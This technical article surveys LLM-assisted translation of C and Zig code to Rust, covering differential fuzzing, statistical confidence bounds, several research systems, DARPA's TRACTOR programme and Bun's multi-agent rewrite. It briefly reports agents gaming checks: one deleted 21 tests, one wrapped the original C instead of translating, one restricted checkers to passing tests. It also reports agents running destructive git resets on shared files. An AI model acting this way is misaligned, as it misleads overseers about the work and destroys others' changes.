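Fuzzers usually start from real files and change a few bytes at a time. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which branches each input reaches. When an input reaches a new branch, the fuzzer keeps it and makes further changes to it.

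A structure-aware fuzzer builds inputs that follow the format's rules. *Fuzzing The Gleam Compiler* (2026) describes a good use for one, because the compiler can turn a program written in the Gleam language into either Erlang or JavaScript, and the two versions should behave alike. The paper's author first paid about $20 for a language model to think up awkward programs, which found one bug, and then turned to generating Gleam code automatically. Using the format's rules doesn't always help. *giflib proto fuzzer* (2019) reports two bugs found by fuzzing giflib, but adding knowledge of the GIF format did no better than ordinary coverage-guided fuzzing.

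The harness also has to pass the same value to the C and Rust versions. Integers are simple to convert, but a C string ends at the first zero byte, while a Rust string stores its length and can contain zero bytes. Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*, analyse each C function's parameters, return type and global variables and generate the conversions automatically. An earlier system passed the values through JSON, a text format for data, but Weiss and colleagues preferred explicit conversions because these gave them more control over which values should correspond.

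Some values have hidden contents. A private encryption key, for example, may have fields that only its own library can read. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Code Translation for Projects with External Libraries*, deal with this when translating Go programs to Rust. A language model writes converters that use only the libraries' public functions and pass each value through a shared format, Protocol Buffers. If *a* converts inputs from Go to Rust and *b* converts outputs, a Go function *f* and its translation *g* match on input *v* when

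*b*(*f*(*v*)) = *g*(*a*(*v*)).

A mistake in either converter, *a* or *b*, would make the comparison meaningless, so the system first converts values to Rust and back and checks that they return unchanged. This check catches lost information but can miss mistakes that cancel out. If one converter swaps two fields and the other swaps them back, the value returns unchanged, but the Rust function receives it with the fields swapped.

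With these checks, Zhang and colleagues translated and matched an average of about 96% of functions across six projects. Each project had at most 498 lines. The inputs came from the projects' unit tests instead of a fuzzer, so the figure covers only cases the developers had already thought of.

### Deciding which differences count

Some differences are errors in the translation, some are errors in the old program, and some don't matter.

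| Old program in C | New program in Rust | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Returns a result | Returns a different result | The translation is wrong, or the old result was arbitrary |
| Returns a result | Panics | The translation is wrong, or the C code overflowed without crashing |
| Crashes | Panics or returns an error | The old program has a bug, and someone should approve the new behaviour |
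| Crashes | Returns a result | The old program has a bug and can't confirm the new result |

When only the Rust program stops, running the C program with a memory checker such as AddressSanitizer can help explain why. The checker catches most out-of-bounds writes, including those that would otherwise do no visible harm, and halts the program.

Weiss and colleagues ignore an error if the C code has it too, and let the fuzzer continue. This is sensible in an experiment on translation, but a company should keep the inputs that trigger these shared errors, because each one may expose a vulnerability in software it still runs.

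Other differences come from the environment the programs run in. Two correct programs may print different times, choose different random numbers or list the contents of a table in a different order. Giving both programs the same clock and random seed is safer than ignoring the times and random numbers in their output, because ignoring any difference can hide an error. For example, a harness that sorts the output lines before comparing them can't detect that the new program prints them in the wrong order.

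A harness can also hide errors by simplifying the old code too much. Runtime Verification copied a parser from the Linux kernel byte for byte and replaced only the code around it. The parser had a known flaw, a mismatch between the step that counted items to decide how much memory to reserve and the step that wrote them. A harness that gave the parser an oversized buffer would have hidden this flaw. The company also tagged and documented every place where the Rust departs from the C, which gives reviewers a list of intended differences to check.

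### Google's giflib rewrite

Google used both real files and differential fuzzing to check its Rust version of giflib, which replaced about 3,000 lines of C. The Taiwanese news report *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* (何, 2026) describes this work by Google engineers Bastian Kersting and Max Hils.

Google's Gemini produced the first translation. The engineers kept the library's original symbol definitions so existing C code could still use it. They had to correct how Gemini handled pointer ownership and reference lifetimes, especially where Rust and C exchange data.

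The team decoded more than 30 million real GIFs with both versions and required the images to match bit for bit. The differential fuzzer ran for six days and 200 million iterations. Gemini repeatedly repaired the translation along the way. The real files covered what ordinary image software produces, including its quirks, and the fuzzer added malformed files that such software would not write.

The fuzzing also exposed two faults in the original C library. Its LZW decompressor, which unpacks the image data, mishandled an edge case, and an earlier patch had introduced an out-of-bounds write. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-26740*, the write happened when `EGifGCBToExtension` replaced an existing block of data without checking how much memory the block had. `EGif` functions belong to the part of the library that writes GIFs, so a harness that only decoded files, like the one from 2019, would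 not have called this one.

Outside researchers later reported the same flaw, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-26740 giflib* (2026) dates its entry to 18 March 2026. Google had already put the Rust version into production, so its systems were not affected. Debian still lists three of its releases as vulnerable. A team that finds such a flaw while testing a rewrite should therefore report it to the old library's maintainers, even if the team is about to stop using the library.

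何 reports that once the Rust version was in place, Google removed the sandbox around image decoding, which shortened the slowest responses. However, the sandbox would also have limited the damage from a mistake in the unsafe code at the C boundary, where Gemini had needed the most correction. Google has released the Rust version as giflib-rs.

Few projects will be as easy to compare as Giflib. It is small, its output for a given file doesn't depend on a clock or a network, and Google had tens of millions of real inputs for it. For a library that keeps a connection open between calls, the fuzzer would have to generate sequences of calls and imitate the server.

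### Using the differences as feedback

When a fuzzer finds an input that makes the two programs behave differently, a model can use that input as a precise bug report to repair the translation. Weiss and colleagues tested this on 50 C files, mostly car software, averaging 40 lines each and containing 76 functions in total. If the Rust translation failed to compile or the fuzzer found a difference, the system sent the error to the model and asked for a correction.

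The first round of feedback raised the success rate by up to 24%, and combining feedback with repeated attempts raised it by up to 50%. Feedback also narrowed the gap between the three models in the study (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and Phi-4), which are all far weaker than current models. The feedback included compiler errors, so fuzzing accounts for only part of the improvement.

Stronger models leave fewer errors for feedback to correct. In Intel's trial on 80 small C projects, Arvinte and Cornelius replaced fuzzing with expert-written tests as the source of feedback. The number of projects translated completely rose from 63 to 70 with GPT-5.4 and from 73 to 75 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

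Weiss and colleagues count a translation as successful if the fuzzer finds no difference before its time runs out. They call this a strong indication of equivalence, given how small the functions are, but not a proof. If a team uses the same check to guide the model's repairs and to judge the result, the model may fix only the cases in that check or, at worst, add a special rule for the input that failed. The team can guard against this by holding back some tests until the end and by running the fuzzer again with a new random seed after the last repair.

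### What a million clean runs show

Suppose the team has made its last repair, and a million new random inputs show no difference. The programs may still differ on some fraction *p* of all uses. If the inputs are independent, the chance that *n* of them all match is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

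*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the bound is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A million test runs without a failure put an upper bound of three in a million on the failure rate. A widely used library might run a billion times a day, so a failure rate within that bound could still mean 3,000 failures a day.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on failures | Failures allowed in a billion uses |
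|---|---|---|
| 7 | 35% | 350 million |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The first row uses the exact formula because 3/*n* is too rough when *n* is small. That row would apply to Krieger's seven scenarios if he had picked them at random. He presumably picked important ones, which is better for finding bugs but means that the formula doesn't apply. The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but a clean run can't show that by itself.

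Estimating how often users will meet an error also requires test inputs that resemble real use. Google's 30 million GIFs may come close, if they are typical of the images its systems decode. Its 200 million fuzzing runs don't, because most of the inputs are broken files that users would never open. The inputs also aren't independent, since a coverage-guided fuzzer bases each one on earlier ones. The fuzzer is good at finding errors, but its clean runs provide little evidence of how often users will meet one.

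Tests provide much weaker evidence about rare features than about common ones. If one image in 10,000 uses an unusual form of compression, a million images include only about 100 of that kind, and the bound on their failure rate is 3%. A customer whose camera always uses that compression could see up to 3% of their pictures fail, even though the overall result looks excellent. Testing extra images of the rare kind is an easy remedy.

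The count also starts again after every repair, because the earlier runs tested a different version of the program. Rerunning the same inputs is still worthwhile because it shows whether the repair broke anything, but they no longer count as a fresh sample if the model used their failures to make the repair. If the team finds one difference in *n* fresh runs and leaves it unrepaired, the bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

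### Inputs that an attacker chooses

The 3/*n* bound does not apply to an attacker's inputs, because they are not chosen at random. Suppose a translation goes wrong only when a four-byte length field has one particular value. A random value has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of matching it. A million random runs have a 0.02% chance of finding the error, and even three billion runs have only about a 50% chance. An attacker who finds the value by reading the source code can send it with every request and trigger the error every time.

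In safe Rust, an error like this shouldn't let the attacker corrupt memory, but it can still do harm. If the program panics, the attacker can shut down a service by sending the same file repeatedly. If the program returns a wrong result, the attacker may be able to exploit the difference between the old and new versions. For example, a mail filter that still uses the old library might classify an attachment as harmless, while the recipient's computer, using the new one, reads it differently.

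Many fuzzers watch which values the program compares and try those, so they do better than random guessing, but they still miss a lot. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two tools that Google runs regularly on V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Over six months, the fuzzer, Fuzzilli, found 37 vulnerabilities, and BigSleep, which uses a language model, found 45. Only 25% of the bugs overlapped. Comparing their finds this way tends to underestimate the overlap, and separate experiments put it at roughly 60%. On either figure, each tool can find many flaws that the other can't. The study looked at vulnerabilities in one program rather than differences between two, but a translation error that depends on an unusual combination of values is hard for a fuzzer to reach for the same reasons.

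Groß recommends using both methods, which are easy to combine in a rewrite. A model can read the old and new code side by side and propose inputs on which they might differ, and the harness can then run each input on both programs. Checking a guess takes only a fraction of a second of computing, and any difference it reveals gives the team a failing test.

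## Choosing a translation method

Once a team has tests that run on both programs, it can choose how to produce the Rust. Researchers have tried three main methods. A transpiler can convert the C into unsafe Rust, which a model then improves piece by piece. A model can translate one function at a time, fitting each into a skeleton of types and function signatures (names, parameters and return types). Or an agent can translate the whole program, deciding how to divide the work.

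The C function below is a shortened version of one translated in *From C to Idiomatic Rust* (Sartakov, 2026). It comes from iodine, a program that carries internet traffic inside DNS queries, the requests that look up website names.

```c
int read_label(const uint8_t **src, uint8_t *dst) {
    int len = **src;             // the first byte is the length
    memcpy(dst, *src + 1, len);  // copy that many bytes
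    dst[len] = 0;                // end the string with a zero byte
    *src += len + 1;             // move on to the next label
    return len;
}
```

DNS stores `www.example.com` as the number 3 followed by `www`, then 7 followed by `example`, and so on. `read_label` copies one of these labels into `dst` and moves the caller's position, `src`, to the next one. It doesn't check the length byte, so if that byte is 200 and the packet ends three bytes later, the function reads memory beyond the packet and may also write past the end of `dst`.

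A safe Rust version needs the packet's length and the capacity of `dst`. Neither number appears in the function, so the translator has to find both in the code that calls it.

### Transpiling first, then improving the Rust

The team starts by running C2Rust on the whole program. For `read_label`, the output looks roughly like this:

```rust
unsafe extern "C" fn read_label(src: *mut *const u8, dst: *mut u8) -> c_int {
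    let len = **src as c_int;
    memcpy(dst as *mut c_void, (*src).offset(1) as *const c_void, len as size_t);
    *dst.offset(len as isize) = 0;
    *src = (*src).offset((len + 1) as isize);
    len
}
```

Each line matches a line of the C, and the function has the same overflow. A model then improves the program in a loop:

1. Choose a function that calls only functions the model has already improved, or none at all.
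2. Have the model rewrite it in safer Rust.
3. Compile the whole program and run the tests.
4. If either step fails, send the error to the model and try again. After several failures, restore the old version.
5. Move on to the next function.

The program keeps working throughout, so the team can stop at any point and still have something that runs.

The difficulty is that a safe `read_label` needs different parameters, while its callers still pass raw pointers. C2SaferRust, a system from 2025, has a model rewrite each function with information about the code around it. SACTOR, from the same year, makes a literal translation first and removes the unsafe code in a second pass, using program analysis to tell the model what each pointer is for. Sim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *ENCRUST*, split each function into a safe inner function and a wrapper that keeps the old signature:

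```rust
fn read_label_safe(src: &[u8], dst: &mut [u8]) -> usize {
    let len = src[0] as usize;
    dst[..len].copy_from_slice(&src[1..=len]);
    dst[len] = 0;
    len
}

unsafe extern "C" fn read_label(src: *mut *const u8, dst: *mut u8) -> c_int {
    let size = **src as usize + 1;
    let len = read_label_safe(from_raw_parts(*src, size),
                              from_raw_parts_mut(dst, size));
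    *src = (*src).add(size);
    len as c_int
}
```

Old callers can keep using the wrapper. Later, ENCRUST removes most wrappers and moves their conversions into the callers. `read_label` differs slightly from ENCRUST's wrappers, which normally contain only conversions and one call, because it also has a line that moves `src`. Sim and colleagues had less success with two libraries that make heavy use of callbacks and pointers to pointers (`src` is a pointer to a pointer).

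The inner function has no unsafe code, yet the overflow remains. The wrapper doesn't receive the packet's real length, so it takes the slice's size from the length byte. The bounds check then compares that byte with itself and always passes. Fixing this requires changing the callers to pass the real length.

Sim and colleagues tested ENCRUST with GPT-4o, now an old model, on 15 programs totaling 198,000 lines of C. ENCRUST's output had 38% fewer unsafe lines than C2Rust's, compared with 23% fewer for C2SaferRust using the same model. ENCRUST's reduction ranged from 2% for a URL parser to 80% for the compression program bzip2, and about 86,000 unsafe lines remained overall.

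All 15 translations passed all their tests, but the method guarantees this, because it restores the old code whenever a test fails. The tests ran only 945 of the 2,366 functions, so a mistake in any of the others would have gone unnoticed as long as the code compiled.

Sartakov calls his version of this method "Ship-of-Theseus", after the ship whose planks were replaced one at a time. He used it to translate iodine's 12,500 lines of C into 10,300 lines of Rust in 37 hours of developer time. After each change, the test system ran iodine's tunnel on real traffic for at least 30 seconds. The models based each revision on compiler errors and failed tests, so the choice of model made little difference. Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model, needed the fewest attempts.

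Some problems involved more than one function and required a person. C2Rust translates each C file separately, so it created six incompatible copies of one network address type, and Sartakov had to merge them before the model could continue. Global variables were harder. When he put locks around three at once, the program compiled and the tunnel connected, but no data moved because parts of the program were waiting for each other. About a third of the pointer arithmetic remained at the end, mostly where iodine exchanges data with the operating system.

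C2Rust can also lose code before the model starts improving the translation. It runs C's preprocessor, which selects code for a particular platform, only once, so the Rust version lacks the code specific to other platforms.

### Translating function by function from a skeleton

EvoC2Rust, another 2025 system, has a model translate the program's types and macros first, along with an empty version of every function:

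```rust
fn read_label(packet: &[u8], pos: &mut usize, dst: &mut [u8]) -> usize {
    todo!()
}
```

Once this skeleton compiles, the model fills in the functions one at a time. A final stage then uses rules and a model to repair the remaining compiler errors.

The method preserves the program's division into functions but lets their parameters change. Here, `packet` includes its length, so a length byte that is too large now causes a panic. But the model has to choose a function's signature before translating its callers. If it treats `dst` as a pointer to a single byte, which the C type allows, every caller will be wrong.

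SmartC2Rust splits a C program into segments that fit in the model's context. It sends the model separate repair requests for compiler errors, differences in behaviour and remaining unsafe code. On its own benchmark of 21 programs, averaging 984 lines, its translations passed every test with 8 unsafe lines, against 1,550 for C2Rust.

Other researchers have struggled to repeat this success. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, 2026) spent more than five days trying to run SmartC2Rust on six larger programs without fully translating any of them. Their best attempt translated about a third of the functions in awk, a text-processing tool. The failures were hard to diagnose because SmartC2Rust has roughly 37,000 lines of code. When Sim and colleagues ran EvoC2Rust with GPT-4o on seven command-line tools, none of the results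 compiled. Both teams were testing competitors to their own systems, and a stronger model might have helped EvoC2Rust. But when a method allows no testing until all the pieces fit together, developers find mistakes late.

### IDEAS and partial translations

Intel's IDEAS also translates a program piece by piece, but it keeps the original C code running so it can test each piece. Ordinary software decides what to translate next, and the model only writes the code. A line at the top of every Rust file makes the compiler reject any unsafe block.

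For `read_label`, IDEAS would give the model the C function, the relevant Rust it had already produced, and examples of C code that calls the function. Those examples might reveal the packet's length. A separate wrapper, which may contain unsafe code, lets the remaining C code call the new Rust code. IDEAS generates the wrapper's signature automatically and rejects the model's answer if it changes any byte of the signature.

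A half-translated program can therefore run the full test suite. If the model gets stuck, the team still has a tested mixture of C and Rust and a count of what works. After translating the last function, IDEAS can drop the wrappers and the unsafe code in them, but C programs can then no longer call the library.

Arvinte and Cornelius also counted individual tests in their trial on 80 small projects. Without test feedback, GPT-5.4's translations passed 88% of the tests and Claude Sonnet 4.6's passed 99%. Seven of Sonnet's 80 projects still failed at least one test, so a manager who saw only the 99% might overestimate how close the work was to done.

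The libgit2 translation was much larger. IDEAS translated about 4,600 functions, types and global variables at an average of 55 cents each. A group of 133 had circular dependencies, so the model had to translate them together. The model never needed more than five attempts to produce code that compiled. But compiling was the only check in this experiment, and the empty placeholder functions passed it.

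Forbidding unsafe code also limits what IDEAS can translate. Firmware that uses assembly language or controls hardware directly needs at least some unsafe Rust.

### Giving the whole program to an agent

*Agentic C to Rust translation* (Schesch and Ernst, 2026) describes the simplest method to set up. Its system, ACTOR, consists mainly of two prompts for an existing coding agent. The translation prompt, at most 536 words long, requires the Rust program's output to match the C program's byte for byte, including its bugs. The agent compiles the Rust and fixes errors until it builds. The other prompt starts a checking stage, in which an agent writes its own tests, runs them on both programs and fixes any differences.

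An agent that can see every caller of `read_label` is free to redesign it:

```rust
fn read_label<'a>(src: &mut &'a [u8]) -> Option<&'a [u8]> {
    let (&len, rest) = src.split_first()?;
    let (label, rest) = rest.split_at_checked(len as usize)?;
    *src = rest;
    Some(label)
}
```

This version returns a view of the label inside the packet instead of copying it, which removes `dst` and its overflow. It returns `None` if the packet is too short. But if `read_label` belongs to a library that C programs use, the agent has to keep the old signature, and the result will look more like C2Rust's output.

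ACTOR, which used Amazon's Kiro agent without access to the tests, passed 325 of the 338 cases (96%) in the benchmark of DARPA's TRACTOR programme. C2Rust passed 204 (60%). However, 128 of the cases are different builds of one digital-signature program, SPHINCS+. C2Rust failed all 128 because two of the program's files declare the same function with different return types. On the other 210 cases, C2Rust passed 204 and ACTOR passed 197, so ACTOR's advantage in correctness comes entirely from SPHINCS+.

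SPHINCS+ also accounts for most of the benefit of the checking stage. Without that stage, ACTOR's score fell from 325 to 230, and 92 of the 95 lost cases were SPHINCS+ builds. Almost any mistake in cryptographic code changes the whole output, so even a simple test will catch it.

Half the lines in ACTOR's translations were unsafe, compared with 70% for C2Rust. Schesch and Ernst attribute most of this unsafe code to the benchmark's rule that C programs must be able to use the translated libraries without changes. Only 1% of ACTOR's code was unsafe on CRUST-Bench, whose C projects average about 930 lines and come with safe Rust signatures.

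The best model in the original *CRUST-Bench* results, OpenAI's o1, solved 15% of the tasks, or 37% when given compiler errors and failed tests. ACTOR solved 56 of 87 projects (64%) without access to the tests and 82 (94%) with it. Schesch and Ernst examined the 26 projects that ACTOR solved only with the tests. They found that 21 of the translations made without the tests were faithful to the C program and failed because the benchmark's tests required behavior that the C program didn't have. Counting those 21 as correct raises ACTOR's score without the tests to 77 of 87 (89%).

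The agent needs people to tell it things that the C files don't contain. When Schesch and Ernst gave it library code but left out the instruction to keep the C interface, only 4 of 149 libraries passed. When they removed the instruction to compile, read the errors and fix them, 70 fewer of the 338 cases passed. Advice on splitting the work into subtasks made little difference, because the agent did that anyway.

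ACTOR translated and checked the whole TRACTOR benchmark for $93 with Kiro, or about $570 with Claude Code. SPHINCS+, the largest program at 6,611 lines, took 76 minutes and cost $3.61.

### Reboot and larger programs

Wang and colleagues designed Reboot for interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language. An interpreter is hard to translate function by function because one feature, such as error handling, may involve code in a dozen files. Reboot therefore divides the program by feature:

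1. Agents list the program's features and which ones depend on others.
2. They remove features from the C program one or a few at a time, testing each smaller version, until almost nothing is left.
3. They translate this smallest version to Rust.
4. They add the features back to the Rust in reverse order, testing after each step.

In iodine, for example, the full version of `read_label` also handles compressed names, in which a special byte points to another part of the packet. Reboot would remove compression from the C, translate the simple function shown above, and add compression once the translation worked.

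The team translated six interpreters of 6,000 to 23,000 lines using Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the translations contained unsafe blocks, and all passed every test the agents had. Each took 28 to 90 hours and cost $460 to $1,780, or 6 to 11 cents a line. People had to step in 1 to 11 times per program, for about five minutes each time. In one case, an agent responsible for checking the tests had deleted 21 of them.

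The translations did much worse on tests that the agents had never seen, passing between 62% and 92% of them. Wang and colleagues also ran a large public test suite on mujs, a JavaScript interpreter. The Rust version had passed every test available during translation, but it failed 1,585 of the 9,853 public tests that the C version passed.

Working feature by feature still helped a great deal. When the agents translated mujs in one go, the Rust passed only 36% of those 9,853 tests instead of 84%. On the largest interpreter, pocketpy, the one-step method failed twice. In one attempt, the translating agent wrote a program that just ran the original C. In the other, the managing agent told the checking agents to look only at tests that already passed.

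C2Rust's translations of four of the six interpreters passed all the provided tests. Its mujs translation failed three tests, and its picoc translation failed completely because C2Rust mishandled variable-length structures. Wang and colleagues didn't run C2Rust's translations on the unseen tests, where these literal translations would probably have beaten Reboot's. Each C2Rust translation contained between 1,199 and 7,701 raw pointer declarations, while Reboot's contained none.

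### DARPA's TRACTOR programme

The TRACTOR programme (Translating All C to Rust) aims to automate this translation and tests these methods on the same code. It began in June 2025 with six teams, whose approaches range from mostly machine learning to mostly program analysis. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (2026), by the programme's manager, Dan Wallach, cites an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line.

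Intel is one of the participants. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes another project, which involves the company Immunant and two universities. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) reports a $5 million award to a group of four universities led by Wisconsin–Madison.

According to DARPA's *TRACTOR* page, a team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the entrants and publishes the benchmarks. The tests began with tiny C programs, some with deliberately awkward code, and moved on to projects of up to about 3,000 lines with difficult pointer use. The evaluators measure how many translations fail and how closely the rest resemble the work of a good Rust programmer. After the first round, Wallach thought it was too early to name winners or losers.

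In a later, much harder test, the evaluators ran six translators on libgit2, the Git library that Intel had also tried. Schesch and Ernst quote the evaluators as saying that "only one out of six teams produced something even close to correct". That team's translator was ACTOR, which also scored highest for style, at 4.2 out of 5, with the next best at 3.6. The result is good evidence for the agent method because the evaluators chose the program, whereas Schesch and Ernst had adjusted their prompts on the same small programs they used for scoring. But they give no test pass rate for libgit2, and "close to correct" isn't good enough to release.

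### How far the results carry over

The table shows the main results from 2026, including whether each system had the tests while it was translating.

| System | Size of the C programs | Model or agent | Tests passed | Unsafe code left | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENCRUST | 15 programs, largest 106,000 lines | GPT-4o | 100% of tests used in translation | 62% of C2Rust's unsafe lines | Not reported |
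| Ship-of-Theseus | One program, 12,500 lines | Several, including Qwen3.6-27B | All checks used in translation | Mostly at the system boundary | 37 developer-hours |
| IDEAS | 80 projects, 150 to 3,000 lines | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73 of 80 projects, without test feedback | Only in wrappers for C callers | Not reported |
| ACTOR | 338 cases, average 132 lines, largest 6,611 | Kiro | 325 of 338 cases, unseen tests | 50% of lines | $93 in total |
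| Reboot | Six interpreters, 6,000 to 23,000 lines | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62–92% of unseen tests | None | $460–$1,780 each |

The ACTOR and IDEAS scores come mostly from programs small enough for one person to read in an afternoon. SmartC2Rust's perfect score comes from programs of about a thousand lines. These scores are a poor guide to a 100,000-line program, where the model can't process all the code at once and types chosen early affect thousands of later functions. The attempts on libgit2 are the best available evidence at that size, and they went much worse. ENCRUST kept optipng, a 106,000-line image tool, working, but it removed only a quarter of the unsafe lines, and its tests ran fewer than half the functions.

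Models newer than those in the table would probably raise all the scores. They wouldn't necessarily remove the gap between seen and unseen tests, since a model can only repair failures it detects or is shown.

### A faithful port or idiomatic Rust

A faithful port keeps the structure of the C code, function by function and sometimes line by line. Idiomatic Rust is what an experienced Rust programmer would write for the same task, like the last version of `read_label` above. The choice between them affects how a team can check the result.

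A faithful translation of `read_label` takes the same inputs as the C function and changes the same memory, so a differential fuzzer can compare the two directly. A reviewer can also read them side by side to look for missing lines. The idiomatic version has no `dst` and returns `None` where the C would read past the packet, so someone has to write converters and decide what counts as a match before comparing it with the C. If an agent has also merged or split functions, it may be possible to compare only the whole programs.

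Idiomatic code leaves less to check by hand, however. The compiler can confirm that the idiomatic `read_label` never reads outside the packet, but it can confirm almost nothing about the C2Rust version. Idiomatic code is also shorter. For the six interpreters, C2Rust's output was two to four times as long as the C, while Reboot's was usually close to the original length. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) found that Clippy, Rust's standard checker for common mistakes and poor style, misses some critical problems in C-style Rust, so C-style code still needs more checking by hand. Translations by people were safer than automatic ones in that comparison, but they too had problems with readability and style.

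Idiomatic translations also tend to change behaviour in ways that look like improvements. Wallach gives the example of a C program that prints a greeting with a name from the command line. Without a name, C2Rust's version crashes like the original, while the idiomatic version prints the greeting with no name. Several of ACTOR's failures were similar. The C programs stopped reading at a zero byte or cut off long lines, while the Rust versions handled the whole input. Schesch and Ernst consider the Rust behaviour arguably better, but another program may rely on the old behaviour, so someone has to check for that before release.

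A team can first make a faithful port that keeps the old bugs, so that it doesn't have to decide about behaviour and structure at the same time. It then checks the port against the C and makes the code idiomatic in small steps, recording each deliberate change in behaviour. Sartakov and ENCRUST both work roughly this way. Schesch and Ernst, however, found it more effective to start again from the C than to repair unsafe Rust, even when the unsafe Rust behaved correctly. Their evidence comes mostly from small programs, where starting again costs a few dollars.

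For a large program with weak tests, I would expect the faithful port to be the safer start.

In a large codebase, a failed test may be the only clue to a mistake somewhere in thousands of functions. To locate the mistake, Sartakov's system runs the old and new versions on the same input, logs what each function does and looks for the first difference. This works only while the two programs have matching functions, so a team that plans to restructure the code should find and fix as many differences as it can beforehand.

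## Running the translation with many agents: the Bun rewrite

Bun's developers chose a faithful port and translated the whole program at once. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, describes each stage in the July 2026 post that Willison relayed. Sumner isn't a neutral observer, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 for much of the rewrite. However, the code and its commit history are public, and outsiders have analysed both.

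Bun runs JavaScript outside the browser, installs packages, bundles code and runs tests. Before the rewrite, it had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, alongside C and C++ libraries that the port did not replace. Sumner had planned to stay with Zig and add stricter rules for managing memory. Instead, he set aside a week to try translating Bun with the new model, though at first he didn't expect it to work.

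He ruled out replacing Bun piece by piece, because that requires temporary code to connect the two languages. He also wanted the Rust to look like a line-by-line conversion of the Zig, so his team could still maintain it.

Sumner ran about 50 workflows in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each workflow repeated the same steps for each task on a list. One agent did the task, two others looked for reasons the result was wrong, and a fourth applied their corrections.

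### The porting guide and the table of lifetimes

Sumner began by talking to Claude for about three hours about how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. Claude wrote up the result as a porting guide, a set of rules for every agent to follow. These rules are illustrations of the kind such a guide needs:

| Zig | Rust |
|---|---|
| `?T`, a value that may be missing | `Option<T>` |
| `!T`, a value or an error | `Result<T, E>` |
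| `defer file.close()`, which closes a file at the end of a block | No equivalent line, because Rust closes the file automatically |
| `[]u8`, a slice of bytes | `&mut [u8]` if the code borrows the bytes, `Vec<u8>` if it owns them |

An agent can apply the first three rules by looking at a single line. For the last one, it has to know which part of the program frees the bytes, and that may be in another file. Suppose a Zig structure for a web request contains this field:

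```zig
socket: *Socket,
```

The asterisk means only that the field holds an address. In Rust, the field could have any of these types:

- `Box<Socket>`, if the request owns the socket and frees it.
- `&'a Socket`, if the request borrows the socket. The `'a` is a lifetime, which tells the compiler how long the reference has to stay valid.
- `Rc<Socket>`, if several owners share the socket and the last one frees it.
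- `*mut Socket`, a raw pointer, which leaves the programmer responsible.

If dozens of agents translate different files at the same time, one may give ownership of a socket to the request while another gives it to the server. Sumner therefore first had agents go through every field of every structure, trace how the program used it, and propose a lifetime for any field that was hard to express in Rust. Two reviewing agents checked each proposal, and the resulting lifetimes went into a table that all later agents could read.

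More agents then checked the guide and the table together for conflicting advice, and Sumner read both. Anthropic adds that he used eight agents for this kind of review, each looking for a different type of failure he expected from experience.

### The three-file trial

Sumner tried the rules on three of Bun's 1,448 Zig files. One agent translated them using the guide, two reviewers compared the results with the original Zig code, and a fourth agent made corrections.

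Anthropic describes a further check in which another agent translated the same three files "like a senior Rust engineer", without following the rulebook. A third agent then compared the two versions and wrote new rules from the differences. The comparison exposed two serious problems that would otherwise have spread through the whole codebase. Anthropic recommends throwing away the trial files, since their purpose is to improve the rules.

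Three files are only enough to find common problems. If a fault affects half of all files, three files picked at random have an 88% chance of including at least one with the fault. If it affects 5%, or about 72 of Bun's files, the chance is only 14%. A team could improve these odds with little extra work by choosing files that differ as much as possible, such as a parser, a network module and a file with many calls to C.

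### Splitting the files among 64 agents

The full translation went wrong after about two minutes. One agent ran `git stash`, which puts uncommitted changes aside, and another ran `git stash pop`, which restores them. Then one ran `git reset HEAD --hard`, which discards every uncommitted change to the files Git tracks. Each command might have been reasonable for a programmer working alone, but the agents were sharing one copy of the repository, so it affected everyone's files.

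The usual remedy is to give each agent its own worktree, a separate working folder attached to the same repository, but Bun's repository was too large for the disk to hold that many copies. Sumner instead changed the workflow's instructions to forbid every Git command except those that commit a specific file. That worked but was too slow, so he divided the files among four worktrees with 16 agents in each.

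He also banned slow commands, including `cargo`, Rust's build tool. A build of Bun takes minutes, and dozens of agents starting builds would have slowed each other down. So the agents translated code without checking whether it compiled. Mike Krieger did use compiler checks during translation in his port from Python to TypeScript, because the TypeScript compiler could check a unit of code in seconds.

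For runs with many agents, Anthropic recommends keeping the list of remaining work outside the agents. A script checks which files already have a translated version on disk and assigns the rest to agents. If the machine crashes, the script can rebuild the list and continue. An agent that cannot translate something with confidence marks it with a comment for a later stage.

At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Two reviewing agents checked every line before an agent committed it. The hourly figures in Sumner's post add up to nearly 800,000 lines on 4 May, though he says none of it worked yet.

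### Compiler errors as a work queue

Zig had compiled Bun's own code as a single unit. To speed up builds, Sumner wanted to divide the Rust code into about 100 crates, which the Rust compiler handles separately. Crates can't depend on each other in a circle, but Bun's code had many circular dependencies.

*Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* describes a 175-line script that an agent wrote to find crates that depended on crates at a higher level. The script assigned 96 crates to levels, with basic utilities at the bottom and the JavaScript runtime at the top. According to the article, the script was written before any Rust code, but its commit time is 5 p.m. on 4 May in California. By then, according to Sumner's figures, the agents had already committed about 750,000 lines.

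If the bundler uses a text-formatting function in the runtime, and the runtime also uses the bundler, moving the function into a lower-level crate removes the circular dependency. One workflow decided where such code should go, and another moved it. Sumner had tried to untangle the Zig code just before the rewrite, but had not done enough.

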